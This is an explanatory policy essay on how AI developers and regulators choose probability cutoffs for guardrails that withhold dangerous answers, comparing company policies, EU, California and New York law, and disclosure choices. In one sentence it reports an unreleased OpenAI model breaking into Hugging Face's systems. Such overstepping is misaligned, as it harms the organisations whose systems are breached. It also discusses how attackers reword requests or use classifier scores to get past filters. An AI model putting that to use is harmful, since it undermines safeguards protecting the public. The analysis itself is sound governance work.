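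OpenAI is now rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The decision came after the Astra results and after another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI also wants to develop safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough. But its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

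Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It added one for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025), which covers models that people could misuse to change others' beliefs and behaviour, resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale". A cutoff should be derived from expected harm, but the company doesn't say how much expected harm is acceptable.

These policies are consistent with what the companies promised. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 of them agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Koessler and colleagues note that the agreement let the companies define those thresholds by a model's capabilities instead of by estimates of risk.

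### What the law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, measures against systemic risks from general-purpose models must take account of the risks' "severity and probability". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Each developer that signs the code writes its own criteria for accepting a risk, justifies them and sends them to the EU's AI Office for review. The criteria must include tiers based on what a model can do, and developers may add estimates of risk. The code also requires a safety margin, without fixing its size, and normally calls for testing by independent evaluators. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine developers of these models from August 2026.

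Under this arrangement, a developer could propose a limit such as one expected death a year, and the AI Office could object to it. But the code doesn't require anyone to propose such a limit.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. Each developer chooses its own thresholds. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any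 developer this rule covers.

New York's legislature went further when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or of doing at least $1 billion of damage. A court might have had to decide how much risk was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, which has no such ban. The New York act takes effect in January 2027.

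Congress could replace both state laws with a national standard. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would make developers submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme before deployment. The programme would collect evidence on how likely serious incidents are, but the bill doesn't set an acceptable likelihood.

| Law or policy | Harm it describes | Acceptable probability |
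|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | None stated |
| New York, RAISE bill as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | None stated ("unreasonable risk") |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | None stated ("sufficiently minimize") |
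| Anthropic, new biological or chemical weapons | Consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse | None stated |
| Google DeepMind, manipulation | Harm "at severe scale" | None stated |

These definitions are not interchangeable. An attack that killed 60 people could count as catastrophic in California but would fall far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If a developer set a cutoff for an attack that killed 50 people and used it for one that killed 2,000, it would be 40 times too lenient for the larger attack, even if deaths in larger disasters get no extra weight. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense in its own policy and covers California's definition in a separate document.

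The laws resemble the company policies partly because the policies came first. GovAI describes the policies as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Because the policies are based on capability levels, lawmakers who start from them are unlikely to set a probability cutoff.

### Developers or regulators

Developers see the requests, know which answers their filters flag and can change a cutoff within days. They can also revise their policies quickly. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. But a company can use that speed to relax rules as well as tighten them. The July version cut the required audience for the full risk report from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the information.

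Critics of letting developers choose the cutoff usually object that developers profit from answering while strangers bear most of the harm, which may make their cutoffs too lenient. Developers also receive only a small part of an answer's benefit, which may make their cutoffs too strict. Suppose an answer is worth $10 to the user, earns the developer one cent and might contribute to an attack that kills 1,000 people. At $14.2 million per death, the best cutoff for society is about one in 1.4 billion. A developer that paid nothing for the deaths would never withhold the answer, while one that had to pay for all of them would choose a cutoff of about one in 1.4 trillion, because it would weigh the whole loss against one cent.

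The developer, following its own incentives, would set the right cutoff only if it expected to bear about a thousandth of the harm. Bad publicity and lawsuits might make its share larger or smaller than that, so commercial pressure could lead to too many refusals or too few. An outsider can't tell which from the developer's motives.

Regulators can claim to act for everyone exposed to the risk, including people who never use AI. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice and say that regulators also have better incentives than companies. But they point out that companies and governments each have information the other lacks. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about malicious groups and society's weak points.

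In the invented risk model for the virus question, a government might have better evidence on how many people intend a mass attack, and the developer might have better evidence on how much the answer would help them. Neither could calculate the added harm probability well alone. A government could give developers its estimate of the number of attackers without revealing how it made the estimate, but developers would have to trust the figure.

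*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 review, treats setting the cutoff as part of ordinary risk management, in which organisations normally set their criteria for acceptable risk while planning, before they analyse the risks. The review finds that AI safety practices often depart from established risk management and may undermine it. It also finds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, which a designer must do before defining a harm event.

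The review sorts problems into three kinds: unsettled scientific questions, conflicts between AI and established methods, and cases where people agree on what to do but fail to do it. A missing cutoff could belong to any of them. The review identifies who is best placed to work on each problem, including developers, regulators, standards bodies and outside evaluators, but proposes no solutions.

### Sharing the decision

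A regulator could set the accepted risk for a year and let each developer derive its own cutoffs. A developer whose sensitive traffic doubled would halve its cutoff without waiting for a new law. Developers would also have a reason to improve their harm estimates, because better estimates could let them release more useful answers at the same total risk. Koessler and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage of regulating risk directly, but they warn that checking compliance takes a lot of effort and expertise. Regulators might have to produce their own estimates.

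A developer could meet any limit by lowering its estimates, so the estimates need checking. Koessler and colleagues suggest breaking the path to harm into steps and giving each one to a different assessor. Someone who estimates only the chance that an attacker obtains an ingredient doesn't know whether the final figure will exceed the limit, so they would find it harder to steer the result. They also suggest that a developer that exceeds a limit could have to notify the regulator, which might have a veto. A regulator couldn't review millions of individual answers, but it could ask for notice before a developer raises a cutoff and let the developer lower one immediately.

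Independent review gives the regulator less power. Anthropic will have an outside organisation review its risk report if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission, can ask for a review in other cases. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. But the company selects them, with the trust's approval, and doesn't have to follow their advice. Anthropic's yearly compliance review covers whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the resulting risks are acceptable.

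A government could instead make developers pay for the harm their answers contribute to and let them choose their own cutoffs. This would work badly for attacks large enough to bankrupt the developer, since it would pay nothing more for any further deaths. Investigators may also fail to trace an attack to an answer. If they trace one attack in ten, the developer expects to pay for a tenth of the harm. Raising the damages tenfold would correct for this on average, but a bankrupt company couldn't pay them. Because users rarely sue over a refusal, liability on its own could push a developer towards the one-in-1.4-trillion cutoff above.

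None of these designs requires public consultation, though a regulator could consult people before setting the limit, as the US nuclear regulator did. Stanciuc quotes Altman telling the Security Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". A consultation on a cutoff would have to show people both errors, answering harmful questions and refusing harmless ones. Otherwise they would probably ask for the strictest limit.

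### Measuring risk against what rivals release

Koessler and colleagues think that when an AI adds to an existing danger, a limit should usually apply to the increase, or marginal risk. They think developers should express this increase in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. This is a reason not to use a fixed log-odds limit, which is relative.

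The increase also depends on the baseline. A developer could compare its model with a world without AI, with rivals' current models, or with its own previous model. Koessler and colleagues warn that developers might even use the models they expect rivals to release as the baseline, and each could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

Suppose ten developers may each add up to one in a million to the yearly probability of an attack, measured from whatever is already on the market. The first releases a model that adds 0.9 in a million. The second measures from this new level and adds another 0.9. Once all ten have done this, they have added nine in a million in total, although each stayed within its limit. A second round of such releases would double that.

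OpenAI's policy allows something like this. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model it judged to be a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI said at the time that it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. These conditions would slow the ratchet but wouldn't stop it if each new release became the next company's reason to relax its safeguards.

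Anthropic also allows itself to argue from marginal risk but makes that argument harder to use. If the comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision, the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. The report must describe what rivals' models can do and what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. The company also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from rivals' models.

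A fixed baseline prevents the ratchet. For new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's policy compares a model's help with what a team could do if the best AI models were still those of 2023. California's law uses a different fixed baseline. It excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a large AI model, so a developer can justify an answer by pointing to a textbook but not to a rival's chatbot.

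The objection to a fixed baseline is that it makes developers refuse questions that other systems will answer, which barely slows an attacker who tries several systems. But harmless users can also get answers from those other systems.

When a rival offers the same answer, the right choice depends on whether attackers or harmless users would switch to the rival more readily. Suppose the answer is worth $2,000 to harmless users and carries $14,200 of expected harm. If 95% of attackers but only half of the harmless users would switch, a refusal prevents $710 of harm and loses $1,000 of benefit, so the developer should release the answer. If 95% of the harmless users would switch as well, the refusal loses only $100 of benefit, so the developer should withhold it.

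Even in the case where each developer acting alone does better by releasing, both would do better by withholding together. This would prevent $14,200 of harm at a cost of $2,000. Neither can get this result without some assurance that the other will withhold too.

### A common minimum

Under a common minimum, every developer would have to withhold answers whose probability of harm is above a shared limit, measured from a fixed baseline, but could set a stricter cutoff. Anthropic thinks it is probably best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough. It also wants countries to harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom.

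Until then, Anthropic has made promises that depend on its rivals. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly advanced model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay its own models if necessary. If it is clearly in the lead, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety itself. It admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. In the more likely case, where some rivals are careful and others are not, neither promise takes effect.

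OpenAI has also called for shared rules. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposes common measurements and incident reports, and its *People must remain in control of the future* offers a starting point for safety standards across companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Like the companies' existing thresholds, these limits concern what a model can do, so they wouldn't determine which answers a guardrail withholds.

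Companies that share a cutoff would also need to measure harm the same way, because a company with lower harm estimates could release riskier answers under the same cutoff. A regulator could keep a secret set of test answers, agree with outside experts on a reference estimate of each answer's harm probability, and require every company's guardrail to withhold the answers above the cutoff. The experts could be wrong, but no company could gain an advantage by estimating harm lower than the others do.

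The minimum would also have to cover models that anyone can download, and apply before they are released. A company can tighten the filter on a service it runs, but it can't recall copies of a model from other people's computers. One developer outside the agreement could make many answers permanently available. The other developers would then have to decide whether to keep refusing questions that attackers could answer with the downloaded model. They would have good reason to answer those questions if the downloaded model's answers were as good as their own, but not where their own models were better.

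If customers leave strict systems for permissive ones, developers who now withhold more than the required minimum may relax until they only just meet it. A regulator could guard against this by adding a duty like ALARP (keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable"), provided the regulator weighed false refusals against the reduction in risk.

### What to publish

The cutoff involves at least four kinds of information that differ in how much they would help an attacker. The argument about secrecy tends to treat them as a single thing that a company either reveals or hides.

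| Information | What the public could do with it | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted risk, such as expected deaths a year | Dispute the value judgement | Almost nothing |
| Numerical cutoff | Check that it fits the accepted risk | Little, without access to the scores |
| Error rates | Compare systems and see what refusals cost | Little from overall rates, more from rates by topic |
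| Detection details, such as classifier weights and training examples | Find flaws, with expert help | Design requests that pass |

The accepted risk has the strongest case for publication, because setting it is a decision about other people's safety and publishing it gives an attacker no practical help. Companies still have reasons to keep it private. If a developer announced that it accepted up to ten expected deaths a year, newspapers would report the ten deaths and lawyers might cite the figure after an attack. A regulator that set and published the limit would take on most of that burden, as Britain's Health and Safety Executive did when it published its limits for workplaces.

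Publishing the numerical cutoff lets outsiders check the developer's arithmetic. They would also need the definition of the harm event and the rule for handling uncertainty, since a cutoff can look strict even when the method for applying it is lenient. An attacker who rewords a request 20 times can already see which versions get an answer without knowing the cutoff. This weakens the security objection to publication, which is that people who know the limit can word requests to fall just below it.

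The score for each request is riskier to reveal than the cutoff. If the system displayed its estimate with every refusal, an attacker could see which changes of wording lowered it and make more of them. The cutoff becomes useful to an attacker who has a copy of the classifier, because they can compute scores privately and send only the requests that will pass. A developer who releases its guardrail for download should therefore assume that attackers can find the cutoff. If the system uses a running risk budget, the amount left is also worth hiding, because it would show an attacker when a flood of risky questions could exhaust the budget.

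Users need error rates to compare products. Anthropic has already published overall refusal rates for several of its classifiers without giving attackers an obvious advantage. A breakdown of missed hazards by topic is riskier because it would show attackers where to look, which is why BioTIER doesn't name the theme that most models failed on. Developers could publish the totals and give the breakdown to regulators and outside reviewers. False refusals by topic are safer to publish and would help a virologist choose a system.

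Secrecy is easiest to justify for detection details. Outside experts may find flaws that the developer missed, but the developer can show them the details under a confidentiality agreement. When Anthropic (2026) planned stronger safeguards, it described four layers of defence, from access controls to rapid responses to jailbreaks, but only outlined its security controls so as not to help attackers.

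California law similarly lets developers remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety from their published frameworks, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Anthropic likewise promises to disclose each redaction in its risk reports. An outside organisation that reviews a report sees almost everything in it and comments on whether the redactions were justified. If a report doesn't trigger a review, readers have to trust the company's explanation.

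A company that interpreted "public safety" broadly could apply it to any of the four kinds of information, so a disclosure rule would work better if it named each kind separately. The public-health laboratory has no use for classifier weights, but if it knew the accepted risk and how often the system refused harmless questions about viruses, it could argue that the developer had set the cutoff too low, or at least decide whether to apply for verified access.
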